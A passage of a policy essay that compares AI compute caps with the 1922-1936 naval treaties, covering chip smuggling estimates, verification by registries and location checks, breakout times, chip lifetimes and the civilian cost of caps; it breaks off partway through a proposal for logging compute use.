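Large data centers are about as visible as battleships. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that other states can identify the buildings and their power supplies. Ansari (2026) reviews 20 technical methods for controlling compute in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and adds that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data center by its heat. The factories that make advanced chips are even easier to watch because there are so few. In 2023, fewer than two dozen in the world could make chips with features below 14 nanometers, the class that includes AI chips.

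Electricity needs can also help check whether a buyer's story is plausible. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion in AI servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Such a mismatch is a good reason to ask where the servers went, though it can't prove the answer.

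The check misses chips that nobody has switched on, because they use no power and give off no heat. At a US Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that computers containing its chips often stay in their boxes at data centers for weeks or months. Small sites are also hard to detect, because a few hundred chips in an ordinary commercial building need no more electricity than many other businesses. Even when monitors find a large, steady load, Ansari points out, they cannot tell from the power figures alone whether it comes from AI training, weather modeling or other heavy computing.

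### Chips smuggled into China

The best evidence on hidden stocks comes from American export controls. Reselling the restricted chips is legal in China, so the smuggling figures measure how many chips get past one government's rules when the receiving state doesn't help to enforce them. Fewer chips might get past a treaty that China had signed, unless the Chinese government itself wanted to cheat.

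Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents that had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total compute and 3 percent of the world's. The estimate excludes chips abroad that Chinese firms rent, mostly legally.

Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. The researchers lowered this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China. They then raised it to account for undetected cases, assuming that about a quarter come to light, and got a median of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles.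 For 2024, it assumes roughly 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Adding a similar calculation for 2025 and an allowance for chips that bypass the sellers gave a median of 700,000.

The two results are close but not fully independent, since they share some press reports and probably count some of the same chips. The detection rate is the least reliable number. Epoch AI used tax evasion and corporate fraud as a guide and allowed a range of 10 to 80 percent, so the same known cases could imply a total eight times larger at a 10 percent rate than at 80 percent.

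Other estimates are no more certain. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. These implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI reports that CNAS's estimate for 2024 as a whole was about 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Legal sales are also hard to count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls it an imprecise science to work out what share of older chips, made for the world market, went to China.

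Trade records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in September 2026 that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, so this is weaker evidence than a hull in a dry dock. In both cases, though, an outsider compares a declaration with a measurement that the declaring party doesn't control.

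Prosecutors have brought chip-smuggling cases of very different sizes. Fortune (2026) describes a Florida case in which they told the court that 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Police stopped two more shipments, one of which contained 50 H200s. In March 2026, federal prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme. Epoch AI puts the chips in that case at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, more than a thousand times the 126 in the Florida case. The indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, though other passages suggest that at least half of the total did.

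Two cases, including the Supermicro case, make up nearly 90% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. The known evidence therefore points more to large consignments than to small lots, though investigators and journalists also have more reason to pursue the large ones.

The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia checked in late 2025, it found about 86,000. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Huang said the company had counted every one. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

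Huang's testimony on 3 December complicated this account. After insisting for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he blamed a supply chain in which chips pass through several buyers, and said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted any. He said the company had no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips but was still investigating, as is the Justice Department. Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's checks, and Nvidia stopped selling to it after getting the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes".

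Nvidia made these chips and did business with the buyer, but it still struggled to find out where they were. A foreign inspector without a treaty right of access would probably do worse.

### Registries, location checks and inspections

Ansari rates each method by how close it is to use. "Near-term" means that it needs engineering work but no new basic research.

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness in April 2026 | Main gap |
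|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | Which chips are at a known site | Usable now | Labor-intensive and not continuous |
| Power monitoring | Where large clusters are running | Usable now, roughly | Cannot identify AI work by itself |
| Monitoring of chip factories | Where production is expanding | Usable now | Does not follow the chips after sale |
| Trade-data analysis | Suspicious flows between countries | Usable now | Depends on what customs offices record |
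| Chip registry | Who holds each chip, from factory to disposal | Near-term | Chips sold before it began |
| Location checks by software | Whether a chip is near where its owner claims | Near-term | Chips that are switched off |
| Location checks with tamper-resistant hardware | The same, against a determined state | Needs research | No finished design |

An inspection can confirm that a declared site holds the declared chips, but it can't show that there are no other sites. A registry comes closer to solving that problem. It gives every new chip a number and an owner from the day it is made, so a missing chip shows up as a gap in the list and inspectors don't have to search a whole country for it. This is practical because there are few advanced factories, provided that China's own factories report as well. For chips already sold, the registry would have to rely on declarations, much as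 the old battleships of 1922 kept their national tonnage ratings.

Location checks use the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometers away, which rules out mainland China. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem closer only if someone else has a copy of its secret key. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and H100s already contain security features that could support the check. A chip still in its box would not reply, so a treaty would need a rule for chips that don't respond, such as an inspection after a fixed number of missed checks.

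Cost and engineering are therefore not the main obstacles to counting new chips. In the United States, the Chip Security Act, a bill first drafted to require location checks on exported chips, has bipartisan support but was still before Congress in early December 2026. The difficulty is greater between rival states, because access that reassures one side can expose the other's secrets. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

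Counting a state's chips reveals less to rivals than recording what the chips compute, and it is easier to verify. The naval powers similarly agreed in 1922 to report a new ship's size but not its armor or speed. A state might tolerate a chip registry and location checks if they didn't disclose what the chips compute, though the location of a military data center would still be sensitive.

### How large a hidden stock would upset a 5:3 split

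If 660,000 H100-equivalents were about 3 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, the total was about 22 million. A correction in Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) equates 1 million with around 5 percent, which implies a total of about 20 million. If a treaty had capped the stock at 22 million and divided it between two states at 5:3, the larger quota would have been 13.75 million and the smaller 8.25 million. The table shows what happens if the state with the smaller quota also has an undeclared stock.

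| Undeclared stock (H100-equivalents) | Excess over quota | Real ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low end of the smuggling estimate) | 4% | 5:3.1 |
| 660,000 (median) | 8% | 5:3.2 |
| 1,375,000 | 17% | 5:3.5 |
| 1,600,000 (high end) | 19% | 5:3.6 |
| 5,500,000 | 67% | 5:5 |

Parity would take 5.5 million hidden H100-equivalents, more than three times the high end of Epoch AI's estimate. A smaller shift could still matter. Japan had wanted 70 percent instead of 60 because, according to Naval Gazing, its planners calculated that the navy needed that much to win in home waters. Under a compute quota, moving from 60 to 70 percent would take 1.375 million hidden H100-equivalents, which is within Epoch AI's range. That would exceed the quota by 17 percent. To make the same gain in 1922, Japan would have had to build its entire battle fleet as overweight as Gorizia.

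A stock of that size would be hard to hide in one place. If $2.5 billion worth of servers, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, needs 100 megawatts, then 1.375 million needs roughly a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Spread across a thousand sites, the chips would need only one megawatt at each, but the slow links between distant sites would hold back a large training run. That slowdown is the closest thing chips have to the naval bound, and it is shrinking. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. The slowdown is much smaller for inference, since separate sites can serve separate users.

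Without a cap, a hidden stock of AI chips soon loses importance. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so chips smuggled in 2025 make up a shrinking share of the total. A cap would stop the legal stock from growing, so the hidden stock would keep its share until the chips wore out. The parties would therefore need a reliable count of existing chips before the cap took effect, when owners would still have a strong incentive to under-report them.

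## Japan's exit from the naval treaties and the speed of breaking a quota

The 1922 treaty gave Japan a legal way out of its quota, so Japan did not need a hidden fleet. Under Article XXIII, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, the treaty would run until 31 December 1936 and then continue indefinitely unless one of the five powers gave two years' notice. Notice from one power ended the treaty for all five, and the powers had to meet within a year of the notice.

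Japan gave notice in December 1934, just in time to leave the treaty on the earliest possible date. It wanted the same limit as Britain and the United States, and its delegates left the second London conference in January 1936 when the other two refused. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, leaders in Washington and London took this calmly and expected to win any building race that followed. Editorials in the *Los Angeles Times* welcomed one. The treaty expired on schedule, and from 1 January 1937 Japan could build ships without treaty limits.

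### What slow shipbuilding did for the notice period

The treaty's replacement rules allowed about three years to build a capital ship. If the new ship was late, the navy had to start disarming the ship it was replacing four years after laying the new keel. Battleships built after the treaty took about that long. The American North Carolina took three and a half years, from October 1937 to April 1941, and Japan's giant Yamato took about four, from November 1937 to December 1941.

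Japan's capital ship quota was 210,000 tons below the American one, a gap of six 35,000-ton battleships. If Japan had started all six on 1 January 1937 and finished them in three to four years while the United States built nothing, Japan would have reached parity in 1940 or at the start of 1941, five or six years after giving notice. Cheating during the notice period would have gained it little. Six battleships started in December 1934 would still have been at least a year from completion when the treaty ended, and foreign attachés could hardly have missed them. Japan actually completed only two new battleships, and the first, Yamato, entered service seven years after the notice.

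Slow building delays the danger when a country breaks a quota, though it does not in itself shorten that country's lead. Rivals who respond a year late will finish a year late, whether a ship takes three years or three months to build. But because warships took years, the rivals could see the keels, debate them, vote the money and start their own ships before Japan's first new one went to sea. With two years' notice, they could even start on the same day as Japan. If a weapon takes only three months to build, a rival that needs a year to respond is exposed for most of that year.

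### The shorter notice periods of the 1936 treaty

The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty in London on 25 March 1936. It limited only the size and guns of individual ships, not fleet totals, so no ratio survived. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* gives the text, which replaces one long waiting period with several short ones. One of these was the four months' notice of each new ship, which began again if the builder made an important change to the design before laying the keel.

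The treaty also contained escalator clauses, which let a member go beyond what it had agreed without ending the treaty.

| What happens | Waiting period | What a member may then do |
|---|---|---|
| The member goes to war and considers its naval defense affected | None | Suspend any part of the treaty |
| An outside power orders, builds or buys a ship above the limits | 3 months of consultation | Exceed the limits as far as its own security requires |
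| Another change of circumstances affects its security | 3 months of consultation | Depart from its announced building program |
| Another power's cruiser building affects its security | The usual 4 months' notice | Build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons |
| A signatory of the 1922 treaty has not accepted a 14-inch limit on guns by April 1937 | None | Mount 16-inch guns |

A member could not invoke the third clause merely because another member was building within the limits. This sensible restriction kept the clause from contributing to an arms race.

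Japan did not accept the 14-inch gun limit, so the maximum went back to 16 inches. In 1938, after Japan refused to disclose what it was building, the three members used the second clause to raise the limit on battleships to 45,000 tons. Three months of consultation did them little harm, because Yamato, the ship they were worried about, took four years to build and was still more than three years from completion.

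### The battleship Hiei and the scrapping rules

A state can also regain strength by restoring what it has retired, so the 1922 treaty set strict rules for disposing of surplus capital ships. The owner generally had to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target. By 17 February 1924, six months after the treaty took effect, the owner had to remove the guns, ammunition, range-finders and radio, and either the engines or both the side armor and the conning tower (the armored post from which officers directed the ship in battle). It had to finish disposing of the ship by 17 February 1925. The treaty forbade anyone to turn such a ship back into a warship, and this ban was one of only two obligations that a power could not suspend even in wartime.

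The 1930 treaty was more lenient, allowing Britain, the United States and Japan to each keep one surplus battleship for training. According to Naval Gazing, the three ships lost most of their guns, their armor and some of their boilers. Japan's was Hiei, which the 1922 treaty had listed at 27,500 tons, about 13 percent of the gap between the Japanese and American quotas. When Japan left the treaty system, it rearmed and thoroughly modernized the ship. The work lasted from late 1936 to January 1940, and Hiei later escorted the carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor. Restoring the ship presumably cost less than building a new one, but it took at least as long.

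A surplus chip would return to service much faster, because its owner can store it and later put it back in a rack, where it will work as well as before. A treaty that let states store surplus chips would therefore repeat the 1930 exception without the three-year refit that made that exception fairly harmless. The stricter 1922 rules are the better model. Destroying a chip is also much easier than breaking up a battleship, so a compute treaty would have little reason to allow eighteen months for it.

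### How long a compute breakout would take

In the earlier example of a 5:3 split, the two quotas were 5.5 million H100-equivalents apart. That gap corresponds to Japan's six missing battleships, and a single data center could nearly fill it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes a site under construction that should hold about 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028.

This comparison overstates the importance of one site, because the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing. At the 3.3-fold yearly rate in Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, a cap set at the end of 2026 would leave a gap of about 18 million H100-equivalents. Filling it would take between three and four such sites, which is still fewer than the six battleships in the comparison.

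Large data centers take almost as long to build as battleships did. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's satellite images and permits, puts the time from construction to operation at just over a year to about 3.6 years. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) found that the time needed to get a site powered and running affects its value more than electricity prices or taxes do. Among the ten countries they compared, major projects moved fastest in the United States and the United Arab Emirates and slowest in Germany. Two states with equal quotas could therefore take very different amounts of time to break them.

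Installing the chips takes much less time. Epoch AI normally assumes 150 days between when a building's roof is finished and when it starts operating, which covers the interior work, the racks and the network. If a quota counted only chips, a state could legally finish its buildings and power lines during the notice period and have only those five months of work left afterwards.

Some states might not have to build anything new. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centers in advanced construction and due in 2027, on only 40 campuses. If 100 megawatts can power about 141,000 H100-equivalents, as in the Supermicro and Megaspeed figures, then 5.5 million would need about 3.9 gigawatts, or about a sixth of that capacity.

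Making the chips is the slow part of breaking a quota, at least for some states. If the world's stock grows 3.3-fold in a year, that year's production makes up about 70 percent of the year-end stock. The 5:3 gap is 25 percent of that stock, so all the world's factories could fill it in a little over four months.

China's factories would need far longer to reach parity. The Institute for Progress estimates that they will produce between 2% and about 4.5% of new compute in 2026. At that pace, China would need 8 to 18 years to make enough chips. If it doubled its output every year, it would need roughly three to four years, about as long as Japan needed to build a battleship. Imports probably wouldn't shorten this by much, because the other side would have every reason to stop selling chips once it received the notice.

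Even friendly buyers have to wait for chips. Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investment newsletter, reports that Nvidia allocates its GB200 chips to customers who commit 12 to 18 months in advance. This is a weak source, and the figure describes a queue during a shortage, not manufacturing time. But it is consistent with the suggestion by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues that the industry's shortage could move to chips. A treaty could usefully require states to declare orders placed a year ahead, much as the 1936 treaty required details of a ship before its keel was laid.

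Breakout time therefore depends heavily on which country leaves. China could install chips quickly but would struggle to make them. The United States, whose companies design most of the world's supply, could double its quota of 13.75 million chips in about 11 months if the factories that make American chips, many of them in Taiwan, cooperated and kept up their previous output. After a few years under a cap, both countries would break out more slowly, because factories with only replacement orders would have little reason to keep spare production lines. But at the start of a treaty, China would have more to fear from a sudden American exit than the United States would from a Chinese one.

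### Twenty-year ships and four-year chips

The 1922 treaty assumed that a capital ship would serve for 20 years, and the 1936 treaty raised this to 26. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's financial model assumes that a data center replaces its chips every four years over its twelve-year life. Users can change the four-year figure, since there is no consensus on it. It is an economic lifetime, because an older chip usually still works but does less computation with the same electricity.

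This difference in lifetime changes how several treaty rules would work. Suppose each party replaces its stock evenly, a twentieth of its ships or a quarter of its chips each year:

| | Capital ships | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Service life | 20 years | 4 years |
| Share of the quota replaced each year | 5% | 25% |
| Building holiday equal to half a service life | 10 years | 2 years |
| Excess over the quota if scrapping takes 18 months | 7.5% | 37.5% |
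| Time to close a 5:3 gap by keeping everything due for scrapping | 13.3 years | 2.7 years |

The last row follows from a simple calculation. The party with three parts needs another two to draw level, or two-thirds of its own quota, and it gains one year's replacements each year:

years to parity = 2/3 × service life

A state could break out this way without building another factory or data center, if it had room and power for the old chips. The naval drafters could safely give each power eighteen months to finish scrapping a ship after its replacement entered service. For a chip that lasts four years, the same share of its service life is less than four months.

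In 1930 the naval powers extended their ten-year building holiday by five years. Naval Gazing explains that a further extension was out of the question by 1935, because Italy and France had started new battleships and the older fleets were nearly twenty years old. A ten-year holiday on building chips would last twice as long as the existing stock of chips.

A shorter chip holiday would end in a rush to replace the stock. At 3.3-fold annual growth, about 70 percent of the world's compute is less than a year old, so most of a newly capped stock would come due for replacement within one year, about four years after the cap. That would be one of the best times for a state to leave, because every party would be placing very large orders for legitimate reasons.

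### Two years at the current pace of AI

Two years was a short time in battleship design, but AI is changing faster. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures this change by the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. A METR paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which largely involve software.

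At one doubling every 3.6 months, a two-year notice period would span 6.7 doublings, a factor of about 100. If the best models could manage a one-hour task when a state gave notice, their successors could manage tasks of about 100 hours by the time the treaty expired. METR measured this trend while compute was growing rapidly and without any cap, so growth would probably be slower under a treaty still in force, though no one knows by how much. If each doubling took three times as long, task length would still grow nearly fivefold in two years.

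The waiting periods in the 1936 treaty are closer to the right length. Four months is 1.1 doublings at the current rate, and three months is 0.8. But three months of consultation would take more than half of the 150 days a defector needs to install its chips, so the other members would have to prepare their response in advance, perhaps by agreeing on how far their own quotas would rise.

A short notice period also leaves little time to expand chip production. Two years' notice is too long when models change every few months, but a state that has to build a chip factory may need longer. The naval powers could set a notice period more easily because their ships, yards and designs all changed slowly.

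### Whether the treaty favored the defector

Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the 1922 treaty, but the treaty bound Japan and the other parties until the end of 1936. The R Street Institute, which holds that the treaty favored the party willing to defect, wrongly dates Japan's unrestricted construction from 1934. The 1936 London treaty still limited the size of American, British and French ships, but its escalator clauses let those countries respond after three months.

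A larger difficulty for R Street is that the United States had not built all the ships it was allowed. *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), by the arms control scholar Michael Krepon, notes that in 1936 the United States did not plan to reach treaty strength until 1942. Krepon quotes Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930 and later blamed Congress and the President, who had public support, for the lack of new ships. Burns and Urquidi's study for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency similarly found that American opinion had become so attached to naval reduction that the government could not credibly threaten Japan with a building race in 1935 and 1936. Naval Gazing suggests that the quotas helped the American and British navies by giving them a target to build up to when governments were cutting budgets.

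Battleships are an exception. After the planned completions and scrappings, the United States would have 525,850 tons of capital ships, slightly more than its quota, so the treaty did restrain it in that category. But the building holiday also restrained Japan's battleships.

*The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) provides the best support for R Street's argument. It describes how President Roosevelt at first responded to Japan's exit with restraint, hoping to draw it back into negotiations. By the late 1930s he had ordered a fleet far larger than Japan could match, and Japan's leaders decided to strike while they still had a head start. Leaving the treaty had given Japan a real but temporary advantage, as Washington was slow to act on the warning provided by the notice period. Maurer and Maurer attribute this advantage mainly to American politics, since Japan's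 naval leaders had bet that the United States would lack the will to use its industrial strength.

According to the U.S. Naval Institute, however, Roosevelt began strengthening the fleet soon after taking office in 1933 and a year later won approval for more than a hundred ships over eight years. Both accounts can be true if Roosevelt was willing to fill the treaty quotas early on but not to exceed them until later.

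American AI companies show none of this slackness. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026. A quota at or below their current capacity would stop construction they badly want, whereas the United States of the early 1930s was leaving part of its tonnage unused. R Street's argument from naval history is weak, but its worry about what restraint sacrifices would apply more to compute than it did to most American warships.

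A quota also barely constrains a state when it is far above what that state already has. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit the German navy to 35 percent of the British one. Burns and Urquidi call this a small concession, since Germany would have needed many years to build past that level anyway. China might see a 5:3 split in the same way, because under the CSIS projection it would have only 1.6 chips for every 5 American ones. But China would reach its limit sooner than Germany would have. If China's stock grew 3.3-fold a year while the American stock stayed constant, it would fill its quota in about six months.

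### Whether technologies catch up after a pause

Some opponents of an AI pause expect a sudden jump when any limit ends, because chips would keep improving during the pause and developers could then immediately train much larger models. Jeffrey Heninger's *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published by AI Impacts, looks for precedents. It defines "overhang" as the gap between what a technology has achieved and what it could achieve if the restriction disappeared.

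Heninger looked at several hundred graphs from two collections, one with 135 entries on the cost and output of technologies and the other with 21 case studies of technical progress. To count as a match, a technology had to show a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the trend because an important input had improved in the meantime. The closest case was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it rose little until 1963, when drivers began using jet engines developed for aircraft. Speeds then climbed quickly for two years, without quite reaching the old trend, and stalled again.

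Fiber-optic cables fit the pattern better on a graph, but their pause came from technical difficulties, not a ban or a war. Heninger concluded that catch-up growth is at least uncommon. Temporary bans tend to become permanent, investors and skilled workers move elsewhere, and suppliers have less reason to improve an input when a major customer stops buying. The last point matters for a compute quota because AI developers are among the main customers for advanced chips. It matters less for algorithms, which researchers can keep improving without buying more hardware.

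In an online discussion of the article, a reader proposed the naval treaties as a counterexample, since the United States built an enormous fleet after they ended. Heninger found figures for the total tonnage of many navies between 1865 and 2011. They seemed to show catch-up growth for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. Criticism from Naval Gazing then persuaded Heninger not to trust the data. They mixed warships with support vessels and active ships with reserves, got the dates of some well-known ships wrong, and in places seemed to be off by a factor of ten. Heninger could find no other data for the period that were accurate to within a factor of two.

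Better data might not settle the question. As Heninger noted, a navy's tonnage mostly reflects how much a country chooses to spend on it, and the United States was arming for a world war. The search also covered very few technologies that a government had stopped and then fully released, so the lack of examples is only modest evidence against a jump after an AI treaty. If a treaty limiting compute ended, the size of any jump would depend mostly on how many chips factories could still make and how far algorithms had improved while the treaty was in force.

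## Converted merchant ships and general-purpose chips

A navy could also gain strength by converting ships outside its quota. Liners and naval supply ships had large hulls and powerful engines, and the 1922 treaty had two rules about them.

Article XIV of the Washington Naval Treaty, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, banned peacetime preparations to arm merchant ships but allowed their decks to be stiffened to carry guns of up to 6 inches. Navies had long armed liners with guns of about that size in wartime and used the ships as auxiliary cruisers. Article XI, which limited cruisers to 10,000 tons, exempted vessels "not specifically built as fighting ships" that carried troops or did other support work for the fleet. A navy could own any number of these support ships, of any size.

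Neither article limited merchant shipping itself. Battleships carry no cargo or paying passengers, so capping them hurt commerce only through the loss of some shipyard orders. The five powers needed only a narrow rule to stop their merchant fleets from becoming reserve navies.

### Japan's convertible aircraft carriers

No shipyard could give a liner a battleship's armor and guns, but aircraft carriers were easier to improvise. A carrier's main weapon is its aircraft, so a fairly fast hull with a hangar and a flat deck can perform much of a carrier's role.

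The treaty openly allowed one kind of conversion. Under Article IX, each power could turn two capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. Japan's Kaga, begun as a battleship, became a carrier this way. Conversion saved money but gained no extra tonnage, because the ships counted toward the carrier quota.

Japan's navy also built auxiliaries that it could later turn into carriers, and it subsidized liners for the same purpose. Most of the auxiliaries were tenders, which supply and repair submarines or seaplanes. The figures for the liners come from a carrier history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

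| Carrier | Original ship | Laid down | In service as a carrier | Standard tons | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuiho | Submarine tender Takasaki | June 1935 | December 1940 | 11,262 | 30 |
| Shoho | Submarine tender Tsurugizaki | December 1934 | November 1941 | 11,262 | 30 |
| Junyo and Hiyo | Liners Kashiwara Maru and Izumo Maru | 1939 | May and July 1942 | Over 24,000 each | About 53 each |
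| Ryuho | Submarine tender Taigei | April 1933 | November 1942 | 16,400 | 31–36 |
| Chiyoda | Seaplane tender | December 1936 | December 1943 | 11,190 | 30 |
| Chitose | Seaplane tender | November 1934 | January 1944 | 11,190 | 30 |

The five former tenders totaled about 61,300 tons as carriers, three-quarters of the 81,000 tons of carrier tonnage that the 1922 treaty had allowed Japan. Converting Taigei took almost a year and Chitose about eleven months, while building the carrier Shokaku from scratch took three years and eight months. Sources disagree on when the navy took over the liners and how long the conversions took. History of War's *Junyo (or Hiyo) class aircraft carriers* dates the requisition to February 1941, which would mean 15 months of work on Junyo and nearly 18 on Hiyo. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, dates it to October 1941 and gives a conversion time of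 under eight months.

Very little of this broke the treaties. Article XIV applied to merchant ships, and the tenders belonged to the navy. Article XI exempted them as long as they were not built to fight, even if the navy planned to rebuild them later. The 1930 treaty replaced this loose test of purpose with a list of features. An auxiliary stayed exempt only if, among other things, its design speed was no more than 20 knots, it could not land aircraft, and it operated no more than three. Chitose, which could reach nearly 29 knots and carried 24 seaplanes, would have failed this test, but it entered service in July 1938, when the treaties no longer bound Japan. Taigei was the only one of the five in service before the treaties expired.

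The liners have a worse reputation than they deserve. Weapons and Warfare describes them as part of a "shadow" program to get around the tonnage limits, but according to another of its articles, planning began only after Japan's withdrawal, and both ships were laid down in 1939. They had a stronger main deck and more height between decks than an ordinary liner. Article XIV would have forbidden these features in 1930, but it had lapsed by 1939. Three older subsidized liners, the Asama Maru class, are the doubtful case. Weapons and Warfare calls them the original shadow carriers, and they entered service around 1930. If their builders strengthened them for conversion, Japan broke Article XIV, though subsidizing them would not have been a breach by itself. The navy never converted any of them into carriers, and all three sank while serving as naval transports.

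Conversion was a gap in the quotas, but it took about a year in a shipyard and usually produced a poor warship. Junyo and Hiyo were the best of the converted liners, but they were slow, had no armor and had too few internal compartments to survive heavy damage. Taiyo, a 21-knot converted liner, joined the fleet in September 1941, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Japanese aircraft carrier Kaiyō*. It belonged to a group of carriers that were too slow and weakly armed for the front line.

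### How AI chips move between uses

AI developers use their chips mainly to train models, to run experiments to find better ways of training them, and to serve customers. All three consist mostly of the same multiplications and additions. To move a chip from one job to another, an operator stops one program and loads the next, which usually takes minutes. In 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek described doing this every day. Its machines served customers in the daytime, and when demand fell at night, the company moved some of them to research and training.

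Chips are not perfectly fungible, as the H20 showed, but a data center equipped for training can serve customers without being rebuilt. Unlike Taigei, the data center loses nothing in the conversion, and its operator can switch the chips from one use to the other and back between two inspections.

### The civilian cost of a cap

A cap on the number of chips therefore also limits their use in medicine, business and science. Even people who want AI to slow down think the lost benefits could be large. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slower progress but predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI, so the prediction should be treated with some caution. The Institute for Progress, which has proposed redirecting compute if automated AI research becomes dangerous, also lists new cures and faster economic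 growth among the possible benefits of more advanced AI.

A cap on chips doesn't determine which uses lose out. Suppose a company spends 66 percent of its compute on improving its models and 34 percent on everything else, including serving customers. A treaty then cuts its stock of chips by a fifth. The company could leave its research untouched and cut the other uses from 34 to 14 percent of the original total. A company that depends on revenue from customers might not do this, but a government in an AI race could order it to. The cap would then do great harm to civilians while barely slowing the work that worried its drafters.

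Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modeled a related choice. In the model, a developer divides its compute among research that makes AI more capable, research that makes it safer, and customers, and a regulator wants more of the safety research. Taking the compute from customers reduces their service now but does not delay better models. Taking it from capability research gives safety work more time, but customers wait longer for the better models. In the model, it is best to take compute only from customers if the better models would greatly improve their services, and from capability research as well if the improvement would be small. The numerical results depend heavily on assumed values, but the model shows that limiting capability research also hurts civilian users, though later.

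### The objection that AI cannot be counted and capped

Some critics argue that AI's civilian uses rule out arms control for it altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that works mainly on nuclear deterrence, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call it a "category error" to apply count-and-cap verification to AI. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology and that states compete over the whole industrial base behind it, including chips, factories, talent and energy. They write that the same model can produce a legal brief, a phishing campaign and a protein design in one day "with no inspectable change in inventory".

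That example is accurate, but it concerns what a model does, while a quota on possession limits how many chips a party has. An inspector can count chips without knowing whether they are used to draft legal briefs or phishing emails. The stronger part of the argument against a chip quota is that it would limit legal briefs and protein design along with phishing campaigns.

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that computing time, model weights (the internal values that make up a model), talent and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". Yet they recommend strict American and allied controls on chips, cloud access and software going to China, and those controls also depend on knowing where the chips are and who uses them. They could fairly answer that export controls don't rely on China's honesty, but they concede that present enforcement has gaps, so the difficulty of monitoring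 affects their policy as well as a treaty.

### Limits on use

One reply to this objection is to leave the chips with their owners and limit what they do with them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) considered the most extreme form, in which a government would enforce a pause by requiring all compute to go to inference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) worked out a milder version, which would limit the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, meaning any work that makes its models more capable. Such research covers training, experiments, the preparation of training data and the company's own use of AI for this work.

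Their proposal has four steps:

1. **Logging.** The company records every job in a database, measured in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). Each entry lists the type of work, the chip and the time, usually with the user, the model and the data. For inference, it also records whether the results feed into training.
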